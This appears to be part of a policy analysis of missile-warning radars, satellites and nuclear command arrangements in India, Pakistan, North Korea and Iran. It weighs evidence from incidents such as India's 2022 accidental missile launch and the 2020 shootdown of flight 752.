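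Jalil calls Pakistan's space programme modest and mainly civilian, and names only the United States, Russia and China as owners of warning satellites. Khan (2019), a former Pakistani army brigadier, agrees in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* that Pakistan lags far behind India in space. Khan describes a National Command Center that gives the leadership one picture combining data from satellites, drones and the three armed services. Imaging satellites and drones could help the leadership judge whether India was preparing for war, but they could not reliably confirm a missile launch.

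China could in principle supply the sensor Pakistan lacks. In July 2025, Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, the Indian army's deputy chief, said that China had given Pakistan live information about Indian deployments during the fighting that May. Pakistan's army chief denied outside help. Singh offered no public evidence, and India has an interest in portraying the two countries as acting together, so the claim is plausible but weakly supported. Even if China did share information about deployments, that doesn't show that Pakistan receives launch warnings from China's infrared satellites.

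Such warnings would arrive late. The Pentagon estimates that China needs three to four minutes to get a satellite alert to one of its own command centres. By then, an Indian missile on an ordinary trajectory would be four or five minutes from its target, and one on a flat, five-minute trajectory would be only one or two minutes away. Passing the alert to Pakistan would take more time. Pakistan's leaders would also have to trust a judgement they could not check against the original data.

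### Coverage by attack route

The entries in this table are estimates based on the published ranges and purposes of the sensors.

| Attack route | Ground radar | Radar aircraft | Infrared warning satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile, Pakistan to India | Probably good around major cities | May contribute data | None known |
| Ballistic missile, China to India | Partial | May contribute data | None known |
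| Ballistic missile, sea to India | Uncertain, probably thin | Few available | None known |
| Low cruise missile, any direction to India | Last tens of kilometres | Good where an aircraft is on patrol | None known |
| Ballistic missile, India to Pakistan | Probably only late in the flight | No known warning role | None known |
| High cruise missile, India to Pakistan | Good on the one route tested | Good where an aircraft is on patrol | None known |
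| Low cruise missile, India to Pakistan | Last tens of kilometres | Good where an aircraft is on patrol | None known |

Some routes have both ground and airborne radar, but two radars don't satisfy the rule.

### The missile accident of March 2022

The missile that India accidentally launched on 9 March 2022, very probably a BrahMos, was easy for Pakistan's radars to detect because it flew so high. According to Dawn, it was at 40,000 feet (about 12 km) when they detected it. An object at that height is above a ground radar's horizon from nearly 400 km away. If the missile had flown at 100 metres, at the speed Pakistan reported, it would have come over the horizon only 40 to 50 seconds before reaching the radar.

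Pakistan's air-defence operations centre detected the missile 104 km inside India. It flew south-west for 70 to 80 km and then turned towards Pakistan, according to the Federation of American Scientists' timeline.

Pakistani accounts probably overstate how complete this track was. *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation*, from the Pakistani air-power institute CASS, says that air-defence units tracked the missile continuously "since its launch". That can't be right if India launched the missile near Ambala, as it says it did.

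The published speed figures aren't quite consistent either. Pakistan reported a speed of Mach 2.5 to 3, but also said the missile covered 124 km of Pakistani territory in 3 minutes and 44 seconds. That is an average of about 550 metres per second, or Mach 1.9 at 40,000 feet. The missile may have slowed as it ran out of fuel and came down, so the discrepancy doesn't prove an error in the track.

Identifying the object took longer. That night, some reports speculated that a trainer aircraft or a drone had crashed. The next day, the armed forces' spokesmen called it an unarmed supersonic missile fired from the ground, but did not name the type. Arab News' *Army blames India for violating Pakistan's airspace by launching supersonic flying object* (2022) reports that the army based this conclusion on the object's height and speed. Officers may have known more than they said publicly. The radar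 track could not have shown that the missile had no warhead, so they presumably learned this from the wreckage.

India could have explained the launch within minutes over a military hotline, but Pakistani officials say it did not. India first publicly acknowledged the accident two days later and blamed a technical malfunction. Indian officials later blamed human error. In August 2022, the air force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures, according to another article by CASS. The change matters because a technical fault might affect other missiles, and Pakistan had no independent way to verify either explanation.

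The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* attributes the calm outcome of India's accidental missile launch partly to timing. A ceasefire was holding, and Pakistan was preoccupied with its Afghan border and India with its Chinese one. Scientific American's *India's Inadvertent Missile Launch Underscores the Risk of Accidental Nuclear Warfare* also credits luck, since both countries have other cruise missiles that can carry nuclear warheads.

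During a crisis, an attack would have been much more likely before the same track appeared, and Pakistan would still have had no second type of sensor to check the track against.

### The fighting of May 2025

The fighting of May 2025 tested the two countries' air defences more than their nuclear warning systems, but it showed that a conventional war can damage the sensors a government would need to detect a nuclear attack. Tripathi and Bommakanti say that Indian strikes hit 11 Pakistani air bases and partly or completely destroyed radar installations, among other targets. They wrote at an Indian institute within weeks of the fighting, so their judgement of Pakistan's performance warrants some caution.

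Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) found in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* that the Pakistani authorities had sought contractors for repairs at several bases, including Nur Khan, Shahbaz, Masroor and Sargodha. This is good evidence of damage, because a government has little reason to advertise repairs it doesn't need. But they specify runway work at Sargodha and don't list damaged radars, so the claim about radar losses remains less certain.

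A destroyed radar can no longer provide evidence that no attack is under way, and a network with few sensors may have no other covering the same route. Officers might even interpret the loss as the start of a larger attack, as NORAD was prepared to do during the Cold War.

Some of the targets also had possible links to nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues had previously assessed that the F-16s at Sargodha had a nuclear role. The nearby Kirana Hills have underground facilities that may handle missiles and warheads. Videos suggested an explosion there, though India denied attacking the site. A radar could have tracked a missile heading towards these places without showing whether India meant to destroy part of Pakistan's nuclear arsenal.

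On 10 May, Pakistan's prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister later said the meeting had never happened. Either way, India had to interpret the report, and such signals would affect how Indian officers judged an unexplained radar track.

Sharma told The Week that all of India's missile interceptions relied on radar and took place as the missiles re-entered the atmosphere. If so, India's defences worked without satellite reports of a launch. Sharma was promoting a satellite system and gave no data on how many missiles the radars detected or missed. His account fits what is known of India's sensors, but it does not show how long before impact the first warnings came.

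### Nuclear posture and launch on warning

India has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and its declared policy is massive retaliation after a nuclear attack. Kristensen and colleagues note growing debate about how firm the pledge is, and Khan says Indian policymakers have hinted at qualifying it. Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who advises Pakistan's National Command Authority, said in May 2024 that "Pakistan does not have a No First Use policy."

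Pakistan intends its nuclear weapons to deter a conventional attack by India's larger forces as well as a nuclear one. In 2002, Kidwai named four conditions that might lead Pakistan to use them: loss of territory, destruction of forces, economic strangulation and domestic instability caused from outside. None of these depends on missile warning. Because Pakistan might use nuclear weapons in response to events on the battlefield, without any report of a nuclear attack, a second sensor would remove only some of the ways a mistake could lead to war.

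A no-first-use pledge doesn't strictly rule out launch on warning, because a government could argue that an enemy has already used nuclear weapons once it launches them. But if the warning is false, the government that launches has struck first. India can be certain of keeping its pledge only by waiting until an attack has landed before it retaliates.

How a country stores its weapons can be a stronger barrier. Samar Mubarakmand, who had led one of Pakistan's weapons organisations, said in 2013 that the country kept each warhead in three or four parts at three or four locations. A warhead stored like that could not be ready before an incoming missile landed. Khan expects that in a crisis the armed forces would move the parts to secret locations and prepare the weapons for launch. That would remove the barrier when false alarms are most dangerous.

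India also traditionally kept warheads apart from missiles in peacetime, a practice that its sealed missile tubes make unnecessary. India was interested in speed before it had these tubes. According to Scientific American, its 1999 draft doctrine called for moving from peacetime deployment to usable forces "in the shortest possible time". That goal is compatible with either launching on warning or retaliating soon after an attack has landed.

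Neither country is publicly known to plan launch on warning. Khan judged in 2019 that neither was likely to adopt it, because flight times are short and neither could count on timely and accurate warning. He thought leaders would more likely wait to give an explicit order, which they could do only if they and their communications survived the first attack. But in a footnote he describes the region as moving towards weapons kept ready, "with launch on warning". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the footnote refers to a long-term trend.

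If Khan is right that poor warning helps keep India from launching on warning, infrared satellites would weaken that restraint even as they helped to expose false alarms. Short flight times would still be an obstacle to launching on warning. India could also use the satellites only to check radar alarms and direct missile defences, and Sharma argues that better detection makes restraint more likely. He has a commercial interest, but the argument is reasonable for a government that plans to wait before retaliating.

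### Machine learning in the two warning systems

Nothing is publicly known about machine learning in either country's nuclear warning system. The available claims about AI concern air defence and surveillance. Kumbar describes India's Mission Sudarshan Chakra, a planned nationwide defence against air and missile attack, as "AI-integrated" and says it will use AI to combine sensor data and predict threats. He doesn't explain what the programs would learn from or how often they make mistakes. He also calls Akashteer an AI system, while Tripathi and Bommakanti describe it only as automated. Jalil quotes a claim that the SBS-III surveillance satellites will use AI to help track ships and mobile missile launchers.

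In 2012, after a cruise-missile test, Pakistan's military announced a "fully automated" command and control system that could follow a missile's flight in real time. That missile was Pakistan's own. Automation is also not evidence of machine learning, since ordinary software can pass on data and draw tracks by fixed rules.

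## The warning sensors of North Korea

North Korea is probably even less able than Pakistan to detect an incoming missile. It has old radars built to find aircraft and no known infrared warning satellite, so it cannot confirm an attack by dual phenomenology. Yet its law requires an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system.

Outsiders know little about these sensors. In *North Korea's Strategic Situational Awareness Capabilities*, CSIS warns that writers on the subject often repeat one another's unverified statements. A photograph of a radar, a government's claim about its range and an analyst's guess about who built it therefore deserve different degrees of trust.

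### Air-defence radars

The fullest public count of North Korea's early-warning radars is *North Korean SAM Network* (2010), a survey of satellite images that found 33 active sites, mostly in the southern half of the country. The types it could identify were mainly Soviet-era, with one Chinese model. "Early warning" here means detecting aircraft in time to direct fighters and anti-aircraft missiles at them.

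The missiles that these radars support are just as old. The most numerous is still the S-75, a Soviet design of the 1950s, according to *Developments of North Korea's Land-based Air Defense Systems* (2024), from the Stimson Center's 38 North. In November 2022, South Korea recovered debris off its coast from an S-200, another old Soviet type, according to *Analysis-North Korea's other missiles* in Lincoln Daily News.

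South Korea's *2020 Defence White Paper* says that North Korea's radar bases cover the whole Korean peninsula. 38 North agrees that coverage overlaps at medium and high altitudes, but notes that mountains block the radars' view at low altitudes. A cruise missile flying at 100 metres would come over a radar's horizon less than two and a half minutes before reaching the radar, and a ridge in between could shorten that warning further.

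As in Pakistan, good coverage against aircraft gives little warning of ballistic missiles. Even a missile fired from Seoul at Pyongyang would peak at roughly 50 km. The warhead of an American ICBM arrives at about 7 km per second, so a radar that first detected it 500 km away would provide little more than a minute's warning.

North Korea displayed a new early-warning radar in 2021, but 38 North had found no further information about it by 2024. Its newer anti-aircraft missile systems have radars that steer their beams electronically, but these radars mainly guide missiles to targets. There is no substantial evidence that the first of these systems, the Lightning-5, ever entered service in significant numbers.

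In March 2025, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un inspecting a radar aircraft, apparently a converted Il-76 transport with a radar dome on its back. Like the Indian and Pakistani radar aircraft, it would help most against cruise missiles. The photographs show that North Korea has built one, but not how well its radar works. A single aircraft also can't keep constant watch, since it has to land for fuel and repairs.

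### The 2023 reconnaissance satellite

North Korea put its first reconnaissance satellite, Malligyong-1, into orbit in November 2023. Marco Langbroek, a Dutch satellite tracker, saw it raise its orbit the following February, so ground controllers could evidently command it then. But nobody outside the country has verified what its camera can do.

An imaging satellite in a low orbit would almost never catch a launch. 38 North's *Resolution Matters*, written before the satellite reached orbit, explains that such satellites circle the Earth about every 90 minutes while the planet turns beneath them, so they return to the same place only after a day to two weeks. The hypothetical missile in the 2003 South Asian study burned for 95 seconds. The chance of photographing the launch site during the burn would be about one in 900 if the satellite took a picture there once a day, and about one in 13,000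 if it took one every two weeks.

The picture would also have to reach Pyongyang in time. A satellite over South Korea or Japan is within radio range of North Korean ground stations and could transmit at once, but a satellite over Montana would have to store the picture until it next came within range, unless North Korea had a way to relay it.

38 North expected the camera to work mainly or entirely in visible light. It could show bombers gathering at an airfield or ships leaving port, which might help officials judge whether an attack was likely.

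### The reported satellite command system

Kim has ordered the military to connect reconnaissance satellites, their control centre and the country's main military intelligence agency in a single command system, according to Daily NK, a Seoul news outlet that relies on anonymous sources inside North Korea. He reportedly assigned teams from five agencies to process images faster, combine them with intercepted communications, relay orders automatically to the intelligence agency's units and lay duplicate fibre-optic cables to underground facilities.

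One of the sources said that the present system works with delayed data and that North Korea lacks the computing power for anything faster. Even if the teams succeed, the result would fuse sensor data to find targets and track enemy movements, not to detect launches.

The report is plausible because any country with a reconnaissance satellite would want to get its pictures to commanders faster. But it comes only from anonymous sources, and it describes an order rather than a working system.

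### Help from Russia

The Lightning-5's radar and missile closely resemble Russian equipment. CSIS's *KN-06 (Pon’gae-5)*, which uses the system's American name, reports that analysts suspect a technology transfer from Russia or China. The resemblance is clear in photographs, but the transfer is an inference, since engineers can also copy a design.

Russia may have given more direct help since North Korea began supporting it in the war in Ukraine. In November 2024, South Korea's national security adviser, Shin Won-sik, said that Russia had delivered anti-aircraft missiles and related equipment to strengthen Pyongyang's defences. South Korean military officials also suspected that the radar aircraft contained Russian parts. Seoul may have good intelligence behind these statements, but it has not published enough for others to check them.

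None of this equipment would detect a distant missile launch. Russia could help far more by passing on warnings from its infrared satellites, as the United States does for South Korea and Japan, but no such arrangement between Russia and North Korea is publicly known.

| Claim | Type of evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea still uses Soviet-era air-defence equipment | Observed in satellite images and recovered debris | High |
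| Its radars cover the whole peninsula | Stated by South Korea's government | Moderate for aircraft, low for missiles |
| It has a new early-warning radar | Observed on display in 2021 | High that it exists, low that it is in service |
| It has a radar aircraft | Observed in state media photographs | High that it exists, low on performance |
| Malligyong-1 reached orbit | Observed by outside trackers | High |
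| Malligyong-1 takes useful military pictures | Stated by North Korea's government | Low |
| Kim ordered a unified satellite command system | Reported by anonymous sources | Low to moderate |
| Russia supplied air-defence equipment in 2024 | Stated by South Korea's government | Moderate |
| Russian or Chinese technology went into the Lightning-5 | Inferred by analysts from its appearance | Moderate |

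### The automatic-strike provision

North Korea's first nuclear law, passed in 2013, allowed the use of nuclear weapons only on the final order of the supreme commander, Kim. Cheon (2019), a South Korean army officer, notes in *DPRK's NC3 System* that the law contained nothing on delegating this authority. Killing Kim or cutting his communications might therefore have prevented a nuclear response.

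A new law in September 2022 addressed this weakness. If an attack places the command system "in danger", a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" under an "operation plan decided in advance" (Davenport, 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*). The law also allows nuclear use before an attack has begun, for instance if a fatal attack on important strategic targets is "judged to be on the horizon".

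The clause doesn't define "automatically." The word could equally describe a computer that fires missiles or officers who open sealed orders, because an army can call a response automatic when it requires no further permission.

North Korea has changed its constitution several times since then. It added its nuclear policy in September 2023 (DW, *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution*, 2023) and revised the text again in March 2026. South Korea's government released the revised text in May, and North Korea published it in November (Reddy, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, 2026). Article 89 now gives Kim command of the nuclear forces, and he "may" delegate authority to use them to the state's nuclear command organisation.

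The 2022 law's automatic-strike clause seems to remain unchanged alongside the new Article 89. Some news reports in May presented the automatic strike as part of this revision, but the wording that Fox News quoted in *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* closely matches the 2022 law, and the published Article 89 covers delegation instead.

Analysts disagree about how much Article 89 changes. *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) calls it North Korea's first mention of nuclear delegation and a possible step towards more decentralised command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) judges that it very probably just makes public some wartime plans that had existed for years. The second view is more convincing, because an "operation plan decided in advance" already required someone other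 than Kim to be ready to act.

### What could trigger the strike

Without sensors that can reliably detect an incoming attack, North Korean officers would have to rely on other signs that their command system was in danger. The clearest sign would be explosions at command posts. These are good evidence of an attack, but a bunker can also explode by accident, and even a confirmed attack doesn't establish that the attacker was trying to kill Kim.

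Officers might also lose contact with Kim. Cheon writes that the North Korean military communicates mainly by telephone but can also use radio and couriers, and that American and South Korean jamming could disrupt Kim's link to the missile forces. In a war, silence would therefore be weak evidence of a strike on Kim. Suppose such a strike would cut the lines 90 percent of the time, and that jamming and bombing also cut them in 10 percent of the half hours when Kim is safe. Silence would then multiply the odds of a strike by only nine. If the odds were one in a thousand beforehand, the probability would still be below 1 percent.

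Under the clause that allows nuclear use before an attack, the evidence could be even more indirect. Officials could use satellite pictures of airfields, intercepted messages or foreign news to decide that an attack was "on the horizon". They would be judging an enemy's intentions, which no radar could confirm before the enemy fired.

### How Kim could keep control

In *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* (2022), Smith and Bernstein, researchers at the US Air Force Academy and the National Defense University, describe five ways Kim might arrange for his weapons to be usable in a war. They interviewed more than 20 specialists but stress that the available evidence is "murky at best". The table adds what each arrangement would require people to know.

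| Model | Who decides | What they need to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic order | Kim, by sending a prepared order to all forces | That an attack on Kim is imminent | Kim may die before sending it |
| Devolution | A named political successor | That Kim is dead or out of contact | The successor could become a rival |
| Delegation | Kim decides on nuclear use, then officers choose how | When Kim should hand over control | Kim may act too late or too soon |
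| Pre-delegation | Officers, under conditions Kim set earlier | Whether those conditions now exist | Officers may misread events |
| Hybrid | Officers for short-range weapons, Kim for long-range ones | All that the models it combines require | It is complex and shares the weaknesses of those models |

Smith and Bernstein use "automaticity" for an arrangement in which a person still gives the order. They treat a "dead hand", in which a machine would launch the weapons if something happened to Kim, as a separate possibility. Most of the people they interviewed doubted that a dead hand would be workable for North Korea, but Smith and Bernstein do not rule it out.

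Kim's system of rule favours the automatic order, because it gives nobody else any authority. But that order depends most heavily on warning, since Kim has to send it before the first missile reaches him. A missile's ordinary flight from Seoul takes about five minutes, and North Korea's radars might give him little or none of that time.

Pre-delegation requires less warning because officers can wait until after an attack before launching. But someone far from the capital then has to decide what explosions and a loss of contact mean. Some interviewees suggested a particularly risky version for submarines, in which captains would fire unless they received a "no-go" order within a set time. A broken radio could then cause a launch. Others thought Kim would never accept the risk.

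Smith and Bernstein think North Korea may be moving towards the hybrid, mainly because it has talked of sending short-range nuclear missiles to front-line units. Article 89, adopted four years later, is compatible with the hybrid but would also permit ordinary delegation. It leaves the choice to Kim, who has replaced his senior commanders unusually often.

### Whether poor warning leads to automation

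North Korea may have adopted the automatic-strike clause because it can't detect an attack in time. A leader who may be dead before anyone confirms an attack has good reason to settle the response beforehand. Smith and Bernstein note that poor awareness of events could cause Kim to delegate too late.

But poor warning is neither sufficient nor necessary for automation. India and Pakistan also lack a second sensor, and neither is publicly known to have a provision like North Korea's. The Soviet Union had both satellites and radars in the 1980s when it built Perimeter, a partly automated system for passing on launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership.

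The threat to Kim's own life explains the clause better. South Korea openly plans precision strikes on the North's missile launchers and decision-makers. Under the 2013 law, a strike that killed Kim might have left nobody able to order a response. Better sensors would reduce this danger only slightly, because a missile from the South would arrive so soon after launch.

North Korea also has other ways to cope with poor warning, and there is better evidence for most of them than for an automatic launch system. One is to hide its weapons, since missiles that an enemy can't find don't have to launch within minutes. 38 North judges that mobility, concealment and underground facilities are almost certainly the main protection for both the leadership and the nuclear weapons. However, according to the Institute for the Study of War, launchers in remote areas may lose contact with the centre, which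 is a reason to delegate launch authority.

If North Korea expects to lose its weapons as a war goes on, it may also fire some of them first, without waiting for a report of incoming missiles. The 2022 law permits this, and *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) describes exercises that simulate nuclear strikes on South Korean ports, airbases and command posts. Han estimates the arsenal at roughly 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026. Early use removes the need to detect an attack in flight, but a mistaken belief that an attack is coming would then start a nuclear war.

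North Korea's storage practices may make a very fast response difficult. Cheon finds it reasonable to think that a party body keeps the warheads in peacetime and that a special unit would take them to the missiles when Kim decided to use them. If so, North Korea could carry out the "immediate" strike in the 2022 law only after it had joined the warheads to the missiles in a crisis.

This evidence suggests that poor warning encourages North Korea to decide on its response in advance, and that Kim's fear of assassination does so even more. The practical danger is probably that an officer with standing orders will act on very little information. The evidence doesn't show that the response will be automated.

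### Machine learning in the command system

Nothing is publicly known about machine learning in North Korea's nuclear command or its warning sensors. The government says more about AI in weapons. *North Korea tests anti-aircraft missiles, conducts attack drill on airport* (Zwirko, 2026) reports that, after tests in November 2026, state media claimed new "intelligent" guidance and targeting systems for missiles. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Kim directed the development of AI for defence at the ruling party's congress earlier that year. Neither statement concerns a program that would judge whether an attack was under way.

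As early as 2014, when North Korea reorganised its missile forces, it said it had automated their launch systems and unified their command. But former officers who had left the country told researchers they had never trained with a computerised command system, and Cheon concludes that only the general staff and corps headquarters seemed to have one. The officers' accounts predate 2019 and come from the conventional army, so the nuclear forces may be better equipped.

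## The warning sensors of Iran

Like India, Pakistan and North Korea, Iran has radars but no known infrared warning satellite, so it can't confirm a ballistic-missile attack by dual phenomenology. Because Iran has no nuclear weapons, the gaps in its warning network now affect air defence and conventional retaliation, and would affect nuclear decisions only if it built a weapon.

### Long-range radars

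Iran has built many radars of its own during decades of sanctions, and nearly all the published figures for them come from Iranian officials. The table separates the officials' claims from the public evidence.

| Radar | Type | Claimed performance | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghadir | Large fixed radar with electronically steered beams | Range of 1,100 km, objects up to 300 km high | Iran says it tested the radar in a military exercise |
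| Sepehr | Over-the-horizon radar | Range of 3,000 km | In 2013, Iran announced a first phase reaching only 300–700 km |
| Falaq | Rebuilt Russian air-surveillance radar | Range of 400 km, including against ballistic missiles | Iran unveiled it in 2019 |
| Matla-ul-Fajr | Mobile radar using long wavelengths | Range of 300–480 km | Iran has shown it in parades |
| Samen | Mobile radar using long wavelengths | Medium range, including against stealthy aircraft | Iran credits it with detecting an American drone |

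The drone was a Global Hawk, a large surveillance aircraft that Iran shot down on 20 June 2019. Iran says the Samen detected it and passed the data to a separate missile battery. The drone was certainly lost, so some Iranian radar tracked it well enough to aim a missile. But a large, slow aircraft is a much easier target than a warhead.

Writers often call the Ghadir an over-the-horizon radar, although its claimed range of 1,100 km is consistent with an ordinary line-of-sight radar. At that distance, the curve of the Earth hides everything below an altitude of about 95 km, so the radar could track a ballistic missile but not an aircraft.

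The claimed ceiling of 300 km matters more, because an Israeli missile on an ordinary path to Tehran would climb to about 370 km. If both claimed limits are exact, a Ghadir beside Tehran would first detect the missile on its way down, three or four minutes before impact. A radar several hundred kilometres farther west could detect it on the way up and add several minutes of warning.

The Sepehr is meant to bounce its signals off the upper atmosphere, so it could detect a launch in Israel directly if it has its full claimed range, but not if it has only the range announced in 2013. The Soviet Union never got radars of this kind to work well enough for missile warning, and no outsider has confirmed that Iran has. Even if the Sepehr works, it would give Iran another radar rather than a different type of sensor.

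Iran also reportedly has passive sensors, which detect an aircraft's own radio and radar signals. These could confirm a radar track of an aircraft but would be of little use against a warhead, which usually transmits nothing.

### Warning data from Russia or China

There is no public evidence that Russia or China passes launch warnings from its infrared satellites to Iran. Such warnings would be more useful to Iran than to Pakistan, because a missile from Israel takes 11 or 12 minutes to reach Tehran. If a Chinese command centre had the alert after three to four minutes, as the Pentagon estimates, it would have seven or eight minutes left to pass it on. For a six-minute flight from Kuwait City to Bushehr, it would have two or three minutes.

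Infrared warning satellites would also have helped only partly against the attacks Iran has suffered. The United States opened the 2026 war with Tomahawk cruise missiles, rockets fired from the ground and other long-range weapons, and also used B-2 stealth bombers. The satellites could detect the rockets but would be little help against the cruise missiles and bombers.

### Iran's losses in 2025 and 2026

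Israel began the war of June 2025 by attacking Iranian air defences with drones and missiles launched from near their targets. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* says these attacks destroyed Iran's most important defences, which let other weapons through. A radar that searches hundreds of kilometres out is poorly suited to detecting a small drone taking off nearby, so some crews may have had no warning before the first explosions.

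Before the second war, Iran had plenty of political warning. The day before it began, the American ambassador to Israel told embassy staff that anyone who wanted to leave should do so that day. Iran could infer from such signs that an attack had become more likely, but not at what hour it would begin. No public account shows when Iranian radars first detected the strikes of 28 February 2026, or whether commanders believed the radar data.

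Pictures taken the next day by Vantor, an American satellite company, show damage to a radar system, drone bases and naval bases, according to *Satellite images show the aftermath of airstrikes at Iran's drone bases* (2026). The fighting was supposed to have stopped on 8 April, but Defence Security Asia, a trade site that should be read with caution, reports further American attacks on radars and command posts near the Strait of Hormuz from 9 to 11 June.

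Iranian officials admit that the war damaged their air defences but have not said how badly. In June, the commander of Iran's joint air-defence headquarters, Alireza Elhami, promised to replace everything damaged in the war (PressTV's *Iran to replace all air defense equipment damaged in US-Israeli aggression* (2026)). A month later, another officer said that crews had already repaired or replaced damaged Iranian-made systems during the fighting (PressTV's *Iran’s indigenous air defense systems rapidly replaced during war* (2026)). Both statements can be true if the remaining losses were mostly foreign-made equipment or came late in the war. PressTV is Iranian state media, so the admission of damage is more credible than the claim of quick repair. Neither statement shows whether the Ghadir or Sepehr radars survived.

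These losses affect how Iran might use its conventional missiles. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that Israeli strikes had destroyed about a third of Iran's ballistic missiles and launchers by 16 June 2025. In *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, Lamson (2026) expects such weapons to be hard to replace. Iran therefore has a reason to fire its missiles as soon as it thinks an attack is coming, on whatever evidence it has. But in both wars it retaliated after the first strikes had landed, and in 2025 it launched seven waves of missiles within about two days, so it doesn't need to act on an unconfirmed warning to hit back.

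### Losses on the American side

Iran's attacks in 2026 showed that even a well-equipped network can lose sensors during a war. Around the Gulf, the United States and its partners had infrared satellites overhead, large radars on land and more radars on ships. Iran attacked the land radars. Its Revolutionary Guards had prepared for this by simulating an attack on an American missile-defence radar in a July 2020 exercise, according to the Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Blinding US Eyes in the Middle East*.

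The largest target was an American-made AN/FPS-132 early-warning radar in Qatar, with a stated range of 5,000 km. Iran hit it on the first day of the war. Satellite pictures showed water from firefighting and debris from at least one of the radar's three faces. Photographs published in April showed burnt components and wiring, but The Aviationist (2026) cautions that they don't establish whether the radar still worked. Ron Ben-Yishai, an Israeli military analyst writing for Ynetnews, said the strike had not completely disabled it.

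Each face covers a third of the horizon. If the strike disabled one, and no other radar covered the same area, coverage would fall from 100 to 67 percent. Under the ratings the United States used in 2011, the rating would drop from green to yellow. If the disabled face pointed at Iran, coverage of the area that mattered most could fall much further.

In Jordan, Iran destroyed an AN/TPY-2, a smaller radar that guides missile-defence interceptors. An American official confirmed the loss to Bloomberg, according to ARY News' *Iran destroys $300M US missile defence radar in Jordan* (2026). TWZ reported that manufacturers had built only 16 of them for all customers, and that satellite pictures showed possible hits at three more sites in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. ABC News counted at least ten strikes on radar and missile-defence sites across the region, as reported in Defence Security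 Asia's *Iran Strikes U.S. Missile-Defense “Eyes” Across Middle East*.

Some early damage reports were wrong. A video from Bahrain seemed to show a drone hitting a radar dome, but later satellite pictures indicated that the domes held communications antennas. Losing those can be as serious as losing a radar, because a radar is no use to a commander who can't receive its data. All three governments censored information about the damage, so its full extent remains uncertain.

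These attacks could not reach the satellites, so the United States could still detect launches, but the radar damage reduced its ability to confirm and track them. Ben-Yishai judged that the damage shortened the warning for Israel and Jordan, that radars on American destroyers made up for this, and that batteries defending Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia were worse off. Claims that Israeli alerts arrived late because of radar damage remain unconfirmed. TWZ points out that losing radars also leaves fewer ways to check whether a track is false.

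### The shooting down of flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The shootdown is the best-documented case of Iranian forces acting on a false reading from one type of sensor.

The most detailed outside account is the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), which draws on classified information as well as Iran's own reports. The Canadian team had no access to the witnesses or to the missile unit's recorders, so several central facts, including the size of the radar's error, rest on Iran's account.

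At about 2 a.m. that day, Iran had fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. It expected a counterstrike and put its air defences on the highest alert, but left the airspace over Tehran open. One of the units it sent to guard the city was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and short-range missiles.

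A Tor crew has to tell the vehicle's navigation system which way is north. According to Iran, the crew moved the vehicle 100 metres at 4:54 a.m. and introduced a 105-degree error in its alignment. The Canadian team doubted this explanation, because such a short move doesn't normally require a new alignment, but found such an error consistent with the equipment. The error would have made an airliner climbing out of the airport to the south-east appear to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

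Flight 752 took off at 6:12 a.m. At 6:13:56, the operator noticed it and classed it as a threat, apparently a cruise missile. The misalignment changed only the direction of the track, so the display should have shown the aircraft's speed and steady climb correctly, though nobody outside Iran knows how precisely it showed height.

Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said the air-defence network had detected incoming cruise missiles several times that night and warned every unit. The United States did not attack Iran that night, so those warnings were false too. They would have led the operator to think an attack was more likely before flight 752 appeared on the screen, which made another false alarm easier to believe.

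At 6:14:19, according to Iran, the operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre. The message didn't get through, and the centre's recordings contain no trace of it. The Canadian team couldn't confirm that the operator had sent it. They found no evidence of jamming and thought an overloaded network or overworked staff could plausibly have caused the failure.

The operator launched a missile without permission at 6:14:39 and a second 30 seconds later. OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight operators, quotes Iranian investigators as saying that firing without contact broke the rules. Hajizadeh said that the operator had ten seconds to decide, but by Iran's own timeline, 43 seconds passed between the first reading and the first launch, including 20 after the unanswered message.

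### The checks that were missing

Several sources of information could have exposed the mistake.

| Check | What it could have shown | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Military clearance for departures | An airliner was about to take off | The military cleared the flight, but whether the operator knew is not public |
| Electronic identification | The aircraft was civilian | Its transponder worked, but the Tor's equipment may have been absent, off or incompatible |
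| The Tor's camera | An aircraft's flashing lights | It was dark, and nobody has said whether the operator used the camera |
| Comparison with other radars' tracks | The Tor's directions were wrong | Nobody corrected the error |
| Permission to fire | A second person's doubts | The operator fired without it |

The camera was the only item in the table that would have measured a different physical effect from the radar. The Tor has two radars, one to search for targets and one to track them. But if both took their bearings from the same navigation system, a common-cause failure would have put both off by 105 degrees, and their readings would still have matched.

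The clearance was probably the strongest check, because it didn't depend on any sensor. Iranian investigators wrote in the *Factual Report* of July 2020 that an air-defence coordination centre had approved the departure about 18 minutes before take-off. So part of the air-defence organisation knew that an airliner was leaving, while one of its crews mistook it for a missile. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch similarly failed to reach the people who needed it.

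Comparing tracks should have been easy, because nine flights had left the airport earlier that night, four of them after the Tor's reported move. Iran says the unit was on standby for most of that time. The Canadian team found this hard to believe of a crew on the highest alert, and concluded that its commanders very likely missed several chances to notice that aircraft were appearing in the wrong place.

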